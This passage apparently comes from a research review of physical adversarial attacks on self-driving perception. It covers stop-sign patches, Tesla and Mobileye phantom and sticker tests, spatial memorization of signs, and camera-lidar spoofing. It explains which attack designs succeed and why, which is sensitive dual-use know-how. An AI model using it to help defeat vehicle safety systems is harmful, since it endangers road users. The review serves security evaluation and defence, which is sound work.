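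*SoK*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that a car's object tracker can also defeat an attack. The study tested three attacks in simulation at 10 to 30 mph, in different light and weather. Two never caused a violation, and the third, ShapeShifter, succeeded only at 10 mph. ShapeShifter hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 metres, but by then the tracker had already recorded it. The tracker deleted that record only at 10 mph, because the car then spent enough frames close to the sign.

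### The redesigned attack

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that in many attacks on driving software, researchers cause whatever error they can and then observe what the vehicle does. To design SysAdv, Wang and colleagues instead started from the violation they wanted and worked back to the errors that would cause it. SysAdv keeps the existing methods for generating a pattern but makes two changes to the views the pattern is optimised for.

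SysAdv's first change is to match how often each sign size appears during optimisation to how often it appears in a real approach. Earlier attacks treated all sizes as equally common, but the sign looks small for most of a real approach. Its apparent size doubles as the car drives from 40 metres to 20, and doubles again from 20 to 10, but the first doubling takes twice as long.

The second change is to ignore distances that cannot affect the outcome. An attacker gains nothing by hiding the sign when the car is too close to stop, or where the detector could not find the sign anyway. In a separate simulated test on YOLO v2, a pattern optimised for a narrower range of sizes fooled the detector in 70.5% of frames on average, compared with 51.9% for a pattern that had to work at every size. The broader pattern did better very close to the sign, where fooling the detector does not help the attacker.

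The researchers printed the new signs, filmed them and repeated the simulation, with ten runs for each row below.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| 2022 attack, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| 2022 attack, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| 2022 attack, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| 2022 attack, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
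| 2022 attack, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Together, the two changes raised the average from 0% to 72%, or to 70% without an extra adjustment that the researchers made only for YOLO v5 at 25 mph. Matching the sizes alone raised it to 20%, and restricting the distances alone raised it to 28%.

For YOLO v3 at 30 mph, the overall miss rate was a poor guide to whether the car would stop. SysAdv raised that rate only from 53% to 70%, but the car went from stopping in every run to stopping in none. Between 15 and 20 metres, the miss rate rose from 12.7% to 94.0%. If each frame in that range had an independent 6% chance of detection, four detections in a row would occur within seven frames in about one of every 20,000 approaches. The detector found the sign in every frame between 5 and 10 metres, but by then it was too late to stop at the line.

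This also explains why SysAdv worked better at higher speeds. A faster car must start braking further away, where the sign looks small and the attack is strong. ShapeShifter worked better at lower speeds because it was effective close to the sign and needed time for the tracker to drop it. So whether driving slowly protects a car depends on the distance at which the attack works.

Wang and colleagues excluded three combinations of detector and speed from the comparison, saying they included only cases where the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. This is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, which listed no violations for ordinary signs at any of the three speeds. YOLO v2 could not detect an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, and a car at 35 mph needs about that distance to stop, so the exclusions seem more plausible than the earlier report of no violations.

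### How far to trust the simulation

The original negative result depended on the car braking hard. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with gentler braking (3.4 m/s²), the original attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With hard braking, it caused none with either tracker's settings. SysAdv caused violations in 90% to 100% of runs under all four combinations of braking and tracker settings.

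The gentler setting increases the braking distance to about 36 metres, but from 35 to 40 metres away, YOLO v5 detected even an ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames. The researchers gave no results for an ordinary sign at this setting, so the detector's limited range may have caused some of the violations.

Wang and colleagues also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides the wearer from a detector. They added the pattern digitally to real footage and fed the resulting detection rates into the simulator. Averaged over three detectors and three speeds, the original pattern led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and their redesign led to collisions in 82%. They reported no runs with an ordinary T-shirt for comparison, but the result is a strong reason not to assume that published attacks on other objects would have no effect on the car, as they did with stop signs.

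Some evidence supports using a simulator. *SoK* compared detection results for ShapeShifter in 20 real drives with results from a matching simulated road, and found an average correlation of 0.75. The simulator therefore reproduced much of the pattern of detections and misses as a car approached the sign. The comparison did not test whether a real car would have stopped.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the effect on real driving systems remained unclear, and that their attack was white-box. They filmed on sunny days with one phone. Their system also lacked some protections that a real car may have, such as the memory for signs found in some production cars. They counted any crossing of the stop line as a violation and did not report how far the car went past it, so overshooting by half a metre counted the same as driving through the junction without slowing.

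### Closed-loop and hardware tests since then

In a closed-loop test, the system's output controls the car, and the car's movement determines the next camera image. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test of SysAdv in a different simulator while developing a defence. Their simulated car approached at 20 to 40 km/h (about 12 to 25 mph) and began to stop after detecting the sign in three frames within a short period, including two in a row. They distinguished missed stops, in which the car never braked for the sign, from marginal stops, in which it halted on the line or slightly past it.

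The car stopped safely for ordinary signs at every speed, but with the SysAdv sign its performance fell rapidly as speed increased. Wu and colleagues weakened the pattern by matching its brightness more closely to the surroundings. At 40 km/h, the undefended car still missed more than half of its stops when the brightness was partly matched, and more than 10% when it was fully matched. Their defence, which uses a changing set of randomly varied detectors, prevented almost all missed stops. Wu and colleagues worked separately from the SysAdv team and used different braking rules, so their results without the defence confirm that SysAdv can affect a whole simulated car.

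Wu and colleagues also tested a printed SysAdv pattern outdoors, and the effect of distance was the opposite of that in the 2023 measurements, where SysAdv had been strong far away and weak nearby. They put the pattern on a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. It had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, but fooled the undefended detector in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. At 40 km/h, a car takes about 0.7 seconds to cover the first 8 metres of this approach. That is 14 frames at the simulator's rate, and the simulated car needed only three detections. The printed sign would therefore probably not have stopped the simulated car from braking, even though the simulated version did.

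Appearing attacks, which make a car react to a stop sign that isn't there, show the same jump from no effect to complete success. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced an attack called *DiffSign*. In an end-to-end test with fake stop signs, it made the vehicle stop in every trial, while earlier attacks in the same test never did. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) studies pedestrians who together create a false stop sign for a simulated car. It scores the driving model's output separately from the car's behaviour, and counts an attack as a system-level success only if the false sign makes the car stop completely.

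Some newer driving systems use a single trained model, with no separate detector and tracker, to turn sensor data into driving commands or a planned path. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these, Transfuser and Interfuser, by distorting their camera images in simulation. Each drive received a score that combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Continuous blurring cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13, and blurring only about two frames per second cut it to 36.

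Other results were erratic. Interfuser scored 74 without any attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, yet it scored 100 under some forms of simulated electromagnetic interference. Sahu and colleagues used a single 1.1 km route, so one collision or delay could change a score a lot. They also altered the camera images directly and tested no physical signs, so the study shows that severe image corruption can defeat these systems but provides little evidence about what a sticker would do.

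*RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026) reports the closest match to the stop sign problem on a moving vehicle. The researchers tested the QCar 2, a small research car, on an indoor track and counted late braking as a failure. The car stopped correctly for all 30 ordinary signs but for only 5 of 30 under attack. With a system that corrected faulty distance readings, it stopped correctly for 24 of 30 under attack. The paper describes ten runs with two stops each, which would make 20 stops per condition, not 30.

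They also varied how long the attack lasted:

| Duration of attack | Frames missed | Failed stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 7–8 | 50% |
| 1 second | 15–16 | 90% |
| 3 seconds | 48–58 | 100% |

This fits the explanation from the simulations, that the outcome depends on whether the detector misses the sign without interruption at the critical time. But Tsai and colleagues made the attack much easier. They overlaid the pattern on the sign after the car had reliably detected it, and timed it to coincide with braking. The pattern also had to cover at least 90% of the sign. When it covered 30% or 60%, the detector still found the sign often enough for the car to stop every time. They did not compare the pattern with a blank patch of the same size, so the car's failures may be largely due to the sign being covered rather than to the pattern itself.

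A test on real hardware can still be unrealistic. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) cited the 2023 study as a reason to test on physical cars, and measured steering errors on a small one. Most of their attacks required the attacker to have already broken into the car's software. Altering each image in many small steps produced an average steering deviation of 0.42 on their scale, but the calculation ran on the car's own computer and cut its frame rate by 68.5%, which may account for part of the error. Overwriting the steering commands produced a larger deviation, 0.72. The one attack that needed no access to the software, false lane lines projected onto the track, produced a deviation of 0.27.

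Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, used an Audi Q8 at real junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. They altered the numbers that described the car's motion, its lane and nearby traffic, which put the end of the predicted path up to about 8 metres from the correct position. The test was open-loop, meaning the predictions did not control the steering or brakes, so the Audi's actual path did not change.

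## Tests on commercial cars

Carmakers keep their driving software secret, so researchers who want to attack a commercial car have to extract the software, develop the attack by trial and error on the car itself, or design it on a public model and hope it also works on the car. Between 2019 and 2021, several teams tried these approaches on one or two vehicles each and reported successes. In a larger test on four car models, published in 2024, the attacks mostly failed.

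### Early demonstrations

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes work on a Tesla Model S. The car had Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. The researchers had extracted the software from the car's computer, so they could feed altered images to its neural networks and read the output.

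The researchers first tried to hide lane lines from the network. Heavy digital noise along a line removed it from the network's output, but lighter noise changed almost nothing. On a real road, patches stuck around a line removed it from the car's display, though the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest version that worked. They concluded that it would be difficult to hide a lane from a moving Tesla with unobtrusive markings, and suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken or partly covered lines.

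An appearing attack was much easier. The researchers put a few small stickers on the road at a junction, and a Tesla steering itself followed them as if they continued its lane and drove into the oncoming lane. The stickers were easy to overlook, and a driver who saw them would have had little reason to follow them. The lab didn't publish the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

The lab also attacked the automatic wipers, which start when a network gives the camera image a high enough score for rain. Barely visible noise raised the score from 0.01 to 0.82 when the researchers fed it straight into the software, but they could not reproduce such fine noise outside the car. Instead, they placed a television in front of the windscreen, in view of the camera, and used the car's responses to improve the displayed pattern until the wipers started. Although the television was conspicuous,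 the test shows that an attacker with access to a production car can adapt a pattern to it without computing a gradient or building a substitute model.

In 2020 the security company McAfee reported a transfer attack on speed limit signs. Its researchers designed stickers that made their own webcam-based classifier misread a 35 mph sign, then showed the altered sign to two 2016 Teslas. Both cars used a camera system from Mobileye, whose cameras were in more than 40 million vehicles. The stickers worked almost immediately. The researchers then removed them one by one to see when the attack would stop working, and found that the Mobileye system was easier to fool than their own classifier. One short strip of black tape on the 3 was enough to make it read 35 as 85.

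An early version of Tesla's adaptive cruise control let the driver set the car's speed to the detected speed limit by tapping a lever twice. When the tester did this, the car began accelerating towards 85 mph, and the tester braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, which overstates what McAfee described.

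Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used "phantoms" instead of altered signs. Phantoms are flat images of a person, a car or a sign that an attacker projects onto a surface or shows on a screen. *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes tests on a Tesla Model X and on the Mobileye 630, an add-on device that warns the driver but does not control the car. When they projected a pedestrian onto the road, the Tesla braked from 18 to 14 mph. In a 2021 demonstration, described in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign into half a second of a video advertisement, and the Tesla stopped when they played it on a 42-inch screen in the road.

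These attacks need no optimisation, because the detector correctly recognises an image of a stop sign or a person. It fails because it does not distinguish the image from a real object. The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have found no solid object there. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had chosen to rely on the camera when the sensors disagreed, because ignoring a real pedestrian would be worse than braking for a false one.

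In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues found that the Mobileye device recognised speed limit signs in the wrong colours but rejected all seven of the wrong shapes they tried. When they projected 21 unusual speed limits, such as 3, 88 and 190, the device ignored 15 and misread five, for example 88 as 80. These results only partly support their conclusion that the device reads such signs as similar real ones rather than ignoring them. In a final test, a drone projected a sign onto a building, and the device reported a limit of 90 km/h on a street where the limit was 30.

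Most phantoms would not fool a typical driver, according to the Ars Technica article *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*. But a driver might not notice one. The Mobileye device treated signs shown for a tenth of a second as real, and a sign that flashes in the corner of an advertisement is easy to miss.

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, also targeted steering. They pointed out that the Tencent stickers had worked on a stretch without lane lines, where lane-keeping systems are not designed to operate. They attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that works in production cars, on roads with lane lines, and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the system.

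Steering is difficult to attack because the car limits how quickly the wheels can turn. Fooling a single camera frame would move a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. An attacker therefore has to fool many frames in a row, and each success moves the car slightly and changes the next image. Optimising over random views, as the stop sign attackers did, does not account for these changes. Sato and colleagues used a model of the car's motion to predict where each error would take it, then redrew the road as the camera would see it from there. They adjusted the pattern to bend the detected lane further to one side. The pattern looked like dirt on a road repair patch and left the real lane lines visible. In their user study, drivers did not find it conspicuous.

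The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a road hazard. In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took 0.9 seconds or less on average. In ten trials with a real car, the car hit a dummy obstacle every time, even with automatic emergency braking on. However, the researchers injected a recorded attack into the car's software instead of putting a patch on the road, so these trials show what a car would do once fooled but not whether a printed patch would fool it at speed.

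### How Tesla and Mobileye replied

Tesla's main argument was that the driver is responsible for the car. In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla called the road stickers "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. Wired's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot* quotes a similar answer that Tesla gave the Ben-Gurion team in 2020.

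In one phantom test, the Tesla swerved to follow projected lane markings, and its owner braked and took over. But if a patch can push a car out of its lane in under a second, even an attentive driver with average reactions would be too late. Many drivers are also less attentive than Tesla assumes. The Ars Technica article on the projector tests cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half of the drivers polled thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was on.

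Mobileye disputed that the tests were attacks. A spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the taped sign would fool even a person into reading 85. This is a reasonable point about the digit, since a 3 with a longer middle bar looks more like an 8. But a person would also consider the road, and would probably doubt an 85 mph limit on a street built for 35.

Mobileye dismissed the tape because it might also fool a person, but it dismissed the projected signs for almost the opposite reason. According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, the company's executives saw no vulnerability because the device had recognised an image of a street sign, as it should. They used the word "spoofing" only for inputs that a person would not recognise as an attack, which excluded the projections because a person would not be fooled by them. Under both replies, an attack counts only if it misleads the camera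 while a person neither notices it nor makes the same mistake, and real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to such attacks.

Neither Tesla nor Mobileye planned to fix the cars that McAfee had tested. Tesla said it would not address the problem in that generation of hardware, and its newer cars no longer used Mobileye cameras. Mobileye said its more recent versions could handle the altered signs. McAfee tried a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera and could not fool it, but described this testing as very limited.

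Tesla treated conventional hacking differently. Tencent's researchers had also broken into the car's software and taken over its steering with a wireless gamepad. Tesla said it had fixed the main flaw behind this in 2017 and strengthened its security again in 2018, and that none of the lab's research had ever affected a customer. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was more generous and responded publicly, "Solid work by Keen, as usual" (The Register, 2019).

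### Thirty combinations on four car models

The early demonstrations showed that an attacker could fool some production systems, but not how often a published attack would work on a car chosen in advance, because each team had chosen its own target and reported the attacks that succeeded. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), the Irvine group that ran the simulated stop sign tests, set out to measure this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and tested hiding attacks on the cars' sign recognition. Only two of the physical sign attacks they reviewed had previously been tested on a commercial car, each on a single model.

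The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars they tested, but said they were four of these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five pairs of car and sign to test.

The researchers used the 2018 stickers of Eykholt and colleagues and two later attacks, from 2019 and 2022. These three were the only published hiding attacks on signs that had transferred between models in physical tests. The researchers designed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered versions of each sign in total. With five pairs of car and sign, this made 30 combinations, and they drove past each one three times.

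None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from their inventors. They then checked that each one worked on the type of model it was made for. The rebuilt stickers fooled their intended detector 60.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% in the original study. The 2019 attack succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% originally, and the 2022 attack 98.7%, compared with 98.8%. Faulty copies are therefore an unlikely explanation for the attacks' later failures.

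The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A driver started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to recognise it, and approached at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car reached a stop sign or just as it passed a speed limit sign. The timing for speed limit signs was later because these cars display a new limit only once it applies.

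| Car and sign | Runs in which the car showed the ordinary sign | Altered signs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | 3 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

The attack worked in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and never worked for the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%.

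Those two percentages measure different things. The original papers mostly counted individual video frames on research models, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches in which the car never displayed the sign in time. The comparison shows that the published rates would be a misleading forecast for real cars, but not that commercial detectors are eight times as robust.

The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The 2022 attack had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars. The 2018 stickers had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but the version designed on Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from Car 2 every time. The version designed on YOLO v5 did not work. For the 2019 attack, the YOLO v5 version worked and the Faster R-CNN version did not.

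The average over 30 combinations also understates how vulnerable one car was. Two of the six ready-made stop signs defeated Car 2 in every run, and an attacker needs only one that works. Wang and colleagues noted that this car was more vulnerable than the research models in the original papers. McAfee had similarly found the Mobileye system easier to fool than its own classifier. Wang and colleagues suggested that the manufacturer might have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, or might be using an older model because cars take years to develop, but they could not check either explanation without access to the software. They reported the results to all four manufacturers.

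The researchers estimated that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by all five candidate brands, although they tested one model from each of only four. Leaving out the untested brand would reduce the share to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. Even this lower share is accurate only if all of a brand's models use the same system.

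### Cars that store a sign until they pass it

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues discovered that most of the cars stored signs for much longer than expected. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there every time, while Car 1 never did.

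The researchers call this spatial memorization. The car records a sign's type and position and keeps the record until it passes that position, however long that takes. The trackers in the simulated driving systems kept a sign for at most a few seconds after detection stopped, so an attack could outlast them. With spatial memorization, an attacker can't undo a detection by hiding the sign afterwards.

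This has opposite consequences for hiding and appearing attacks. Suppose the approach to a sign consists of m stages, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. A hiding attack has to succeed at every stage, because a single detection puts the sign in memory. An appearing attack has to succeed at only one. If h₁ to hₘ are the chances of hiding the sign at each stage, a₁ to aₘ are the chances of making a false one appear, and the stages are independent, then

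chance that hiding succeeds = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

chance that appearing succeeds = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

With nine stages, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each stage has a 0.9⁹, or about 39%, chance of succeeding overall. An attack that makes a false sign appear only 10% of the time at each stage has a 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%, chance. The appearing attack is therefore more likely to work on the car, despite its much lower success rate frame by frame.

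The gap is also large when the two attacks are equally strong. If each works half the time at each of five stages, a hiding attack succeeds in about 3% of approaches and an appearing attack in about 97%. A defence against hiding therefore only has to reveal the sign once, while a defence against appearing attacks must work at every stage.

Wang and colleagues calculate the number of stages, m, as d/(v·t), where d is the distance at which the detector can first find an ordinary sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time the car needs to store a sign. Researchers usually measure an attack's success rate over a few fixed ranges of distance, which rarely match these stages. With n ranges, the formula raises each range's success rate to the power m/n and then multiplies the results, so a range that contains several stages counts several times.

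Wang and colleagues used these formulas to re-examine the three hiding attacks on public detectors. They printed the signs, tested them outdoors at up to 30 metres, and averaged the results over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second. The transfer figures are averages over six other detectors.

| Attack | White-box, average of frames | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, average of frames | Transfer, whole approach |
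|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| 2019 attack | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| 2022 attack | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail because it works poorly at one range of distances. The 2022 attack hid the sign from the detector it was designed against in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where a car with this kind of memory would almost certainly store the sign. Over a whole approach, the 2018 stickers did better against other detectors than against the one they were designed against, because the white-box results included a range where the stickers worked only 10% of the time.

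The 2019 paper also proposed an appearing attack. On the paper's own detector, this attack fooled only about a third as many frames as the hiding attack, but the formula gives it an 87.6% chance of success over a whole approach, compared with 45.1% for hiding. On other detectors, the chances are 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding. Because appearing attacks are already likely to succeed over a whole approach, attackers gain little from more sophisticated designs. One published refinement raised the frame-by-frame rate of an appearing attack by about 22%, but its chance of success over the whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

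### How much the memory explains

Wang and colleagues consider memory a major reason why the attacks failed on commercial cars, and point out that their formula predicts a low transfer rate of about 13%. But memory can't explain every failure, because all six attacks also failed on Car 1, which did not store signs. Nor did it guarantee protection, since two attacks succeeded on Car 2, which did store them. Some of the attacks may not have transferred to the cars' detectors, as happened with several of the stop sign patterns of 2017 and 2018.

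The formulas also treat the stages as independent, but the stages of a real approach share the same conditions, as neighbouring video frames do. In the extreme case where one shared condition decides every stage, the hiding attack in the nine-stage example would succeed in 90% of approaches and the appearing attack in 10%. The true figures probably lie between these and the ones the formulas give. When both attacks are equally strong at each stage, however, the appearing attack succeeds at least as often as the hiding attack, because it needs to succeed at only one stage, while the hiding attack must succeed at all of them.

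The hiding formula may make attacks look weaker than they are, because it counts any detection before the car passes the stop sign as a failure for the attacker, even if the detection comes too late for the car to brake. The formula estimates whether the dashboard will show the sign before the car passes it. The commercial tests also measured only this, and nobody tested whether a car would drive through a junction.

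The early demonstrations fit the idea that appearing attacks are easier. Tencent's researchers struggled to hide a lane line but created a false one with a few stickers, and the phantom attacks took only a fraction of a second. But the demonstrations involved different functions from different manufacturers, and the researchers did not test whether memory was involved, so the agreement is suggestive at most. Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on their four cars.

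### Conditions the four-car test did not cover

The slow driving probably helped the cars resist the attacks. By the researchers' formula, a car that recognises signs from 30 metres away and needs one second to store them has about 13 stages at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each stage would succeed in about 24% of approaches at 5 mph and about 79% at 30 mph. The researchers chose 5 mph because it was the car park's speed limit. For a car with spatial memorization, the failed attacks are therefore weaker evidence about normal driving than they appear.

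All the tests also took place in bright sunshine, and three runs per sign are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. Wang and colleagues explained that testing 14 signs three times took over two hours per car, and that the light would have changed too much for a fair comparison if they had done many more runs. Maps are unlikely to explain the failures, because no map could have included temporary signs on a car park roof. On a public road, a car with a map of speed limits might have a second source of information that these cars lacked in the tests.

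The choice of attacks matters more. The newest dated from 2022, and the researchers left out their own SysAdv, the redesigned attack that made simulated cars run stop signs, because nobody had shown that it transferred between models in physical tests. They also did not test attacks that change one sign into another, as McAfee's tape did. The results describe cars from 2023 and 2024. The 2026 experiment with an Audi Q8 does not update them because it did not test the car's cameras.

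Above all, Wang and colleagues designed every pattern on public detectors and tested it without adapting it to the cars. This is a fair test of an attacker who downloads a published method and uses it unchanged. A more determined attacker could buy or rent the same model of car, put up a sign, watch the dashboard and revise the pattern, much as Tencent's researchers did with the wipers. The 28 failures are weak evidence of how that attacker would fare.

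## Cars that combine cameras with lidar

The attacks on commercial cars exploited driver-assistance systems that relied mainly on cameras. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, usually combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Many security researchers have regarded this combination as a general defence, because a sticker that fools a camera hardly affects lidar measurements.

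### The argument for a second sensor

A lidar unit fires infrared pulses in many directions and times the echoes. The distance to a surface is the speed of light multiplied by the echo time, divided by two because the pulse travels there and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface is 30 metres away. Each echo gives one point. Together the points form a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings, called a point cloud, and software looks for objects in it.

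Fusion combines information from the sensors. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving*, distinguish early fusion, which merges the raw data before any decision, from late fusion, which combines the conclusions drawn from each sensor. Deep fusion mixes data, features and decisions at several stages. The open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware use late fusion with hand-written rules.

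*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains why combining the two sensors might protect a car, then challenges that argument. If an attacker leaves one sensor alone, some fusion method could always rely on that sensor and reject the false reading. Fooling both sensors also looked difficult, because paint changes an object's colour but not its shape, which lidar measures, and nobody had shown that a laser aimed at a lidar could also fool a camera's detector. An attacker would therefore seem to need two separate attacks that work at the same time on a moving car.

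The weakness of combining sensors is that the car needs a rule for which one to trust when they disagree. Suppose an attacker can fool each sensor half the time, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attack that hides a real obstacle must fool both sensors and succeeds 25% of the time, but an attack that fakes an obstacle needs to fool only one and succeeds 75% of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, hiding one succeeds 75% of the time and faking one succeeds 25% of the time. A second sensor can therefore make one kind of attack harder and the other easier. A majority vote among three sensors can make both harder, provided that the attacker rarely fools any one of them.

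The argument also applies better to obstacles than to signs. Lidar can detect a flat panel at the roadside, but it captures colour and texture poorly, so it is little help in checking whether the camera system has identified the sign correctly.

### False points

An attacker can create false points by firing laser pulses at the lidar, which records them as echoes. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried this against Apollo's lidar software. They recorded false points indoors on a Velodyne VLP-16, a common older lidar, and added them to data from real roads.

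The researchers' first attempts all failed. They replayed recorded attacks, tried 100 different angles and then 100 random shapes, but Apollo never reported an obstacle. They could reliably create only about 60 lidar points, while a real car close ahead can produce a thousand or more.

They then optimised the position and shape of the false points against Apollo's neural network, to which they had white-box access. With 60 points, they made a false obstacle appear just ahead of the car in about 75% of cases. In one example, Apollo grouped only 20 false points with reflections from the ground into an obstacle of 283 points. When the researchers replayed successful examples in Apollo's simulator, a car travelling at 43 km/h made an emergency stop, and another stayed at a junction after the light turned green.

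In this experiment, as in the stop sign dispute, untargeted attempts failed and optimised ones then succeeded. But it tested only the lidar part of Apollo, so it could not show whether a camera would have prevented the error. The simulator also did not model vehicle physics, and nobody had aimed a laser at a moving car.

### One object that fools both sensors

In the 2021 study, Cao and colleagues attacked camera-lidar fusion by changing an object's shape, which affects both where laser pulses reflect and how the object looks in a photograph. They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated what both sensors would record. They then moved points on its surface by a few centimetres, step by step, to lower the detection scores of the camera and lidar models together.

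The researchers tested four combinations of camera and lidar models from Apollo and Autoware, each on 100 recorded road scenes. They counted an attack as successful only if both models missed the object, so no rule for combining the two results could have recovered it. The success rate was 100% for cones and benches and 91% to 97% for a child-sized toy car. Random changes to the cone's shape, similar in size to the optimised ones, worked in only 8% of scenes, so the optimisation mattered much more than the odd shape.

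In a simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. Neither the camera nor the lidar detected the altered cone in any frame, so the tracker received no detections of it.

The physical tests were more limited. The team drove a lidar-equipped vehicle around a 3D-printed 75 cm cube, and Apollo's lidar model missed the cube in 107 of 108 frames. It missed an ordinary box in 15 of 99. The team then lost access to the vehicle, so it tested both sensors on a miniature road with a small printed cone. The camera and lidar models both missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system found an ordinary cone at 19. At full scale, these positions would be only 3 to 3.5 metres from the car, so the test did not cover a car's whole approach to the cone.

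These results undermine the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If a camera and a lidar each miss an ordinary object 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both miss it only 0.25% of the time. That calculation doesn't apply to an object designed to defeat both. But the attack required detailed knowledge of both models. Objects designed for one combination of models fooled another about 75% of the time, but most pairs of combinations shared either a camera model or a lidar model. A robotaxi with private software might share neither with the combination an attacker designed for. The study also left out learned fusion, in which a neural network combines the sensor data.

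### Newer lidar units

Most early research on false points used the VLP-16 lidar. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) studied nine lidar models and found the VLP-16 unusually easy to control. With better equipment, the researchers could make it register more than 6,000 false points, enough to draw a complete car. An attacker who can do this doesn't need to exploit the neural network, because the network correctly recognises a car in false data, much as Tesla's camera recognised projected pedestrians.

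None of the other lidars measured allowed such control. Many newer ones vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker can't predict when a false echo should arrive. Others use pulse fingerprinting, which sends pulses with a particular spacing and rejects echoes that don't match. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, not for security. Stronger fingerprinting reduces a lidar's range, because eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. Splitting each measurement into four pulses would roughly halve the range.

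In simulated attacks meant to make five detection models report a false car, random timing cut the success rate from 80–100% to averages of 16–34%. But the benefit depended on the detector's training data. One detector still reported the false car every time when trained on the nuScenes dataset, because it would recognise a car from as few as ten points. This sensitivity also made real cars harder to hide from it.

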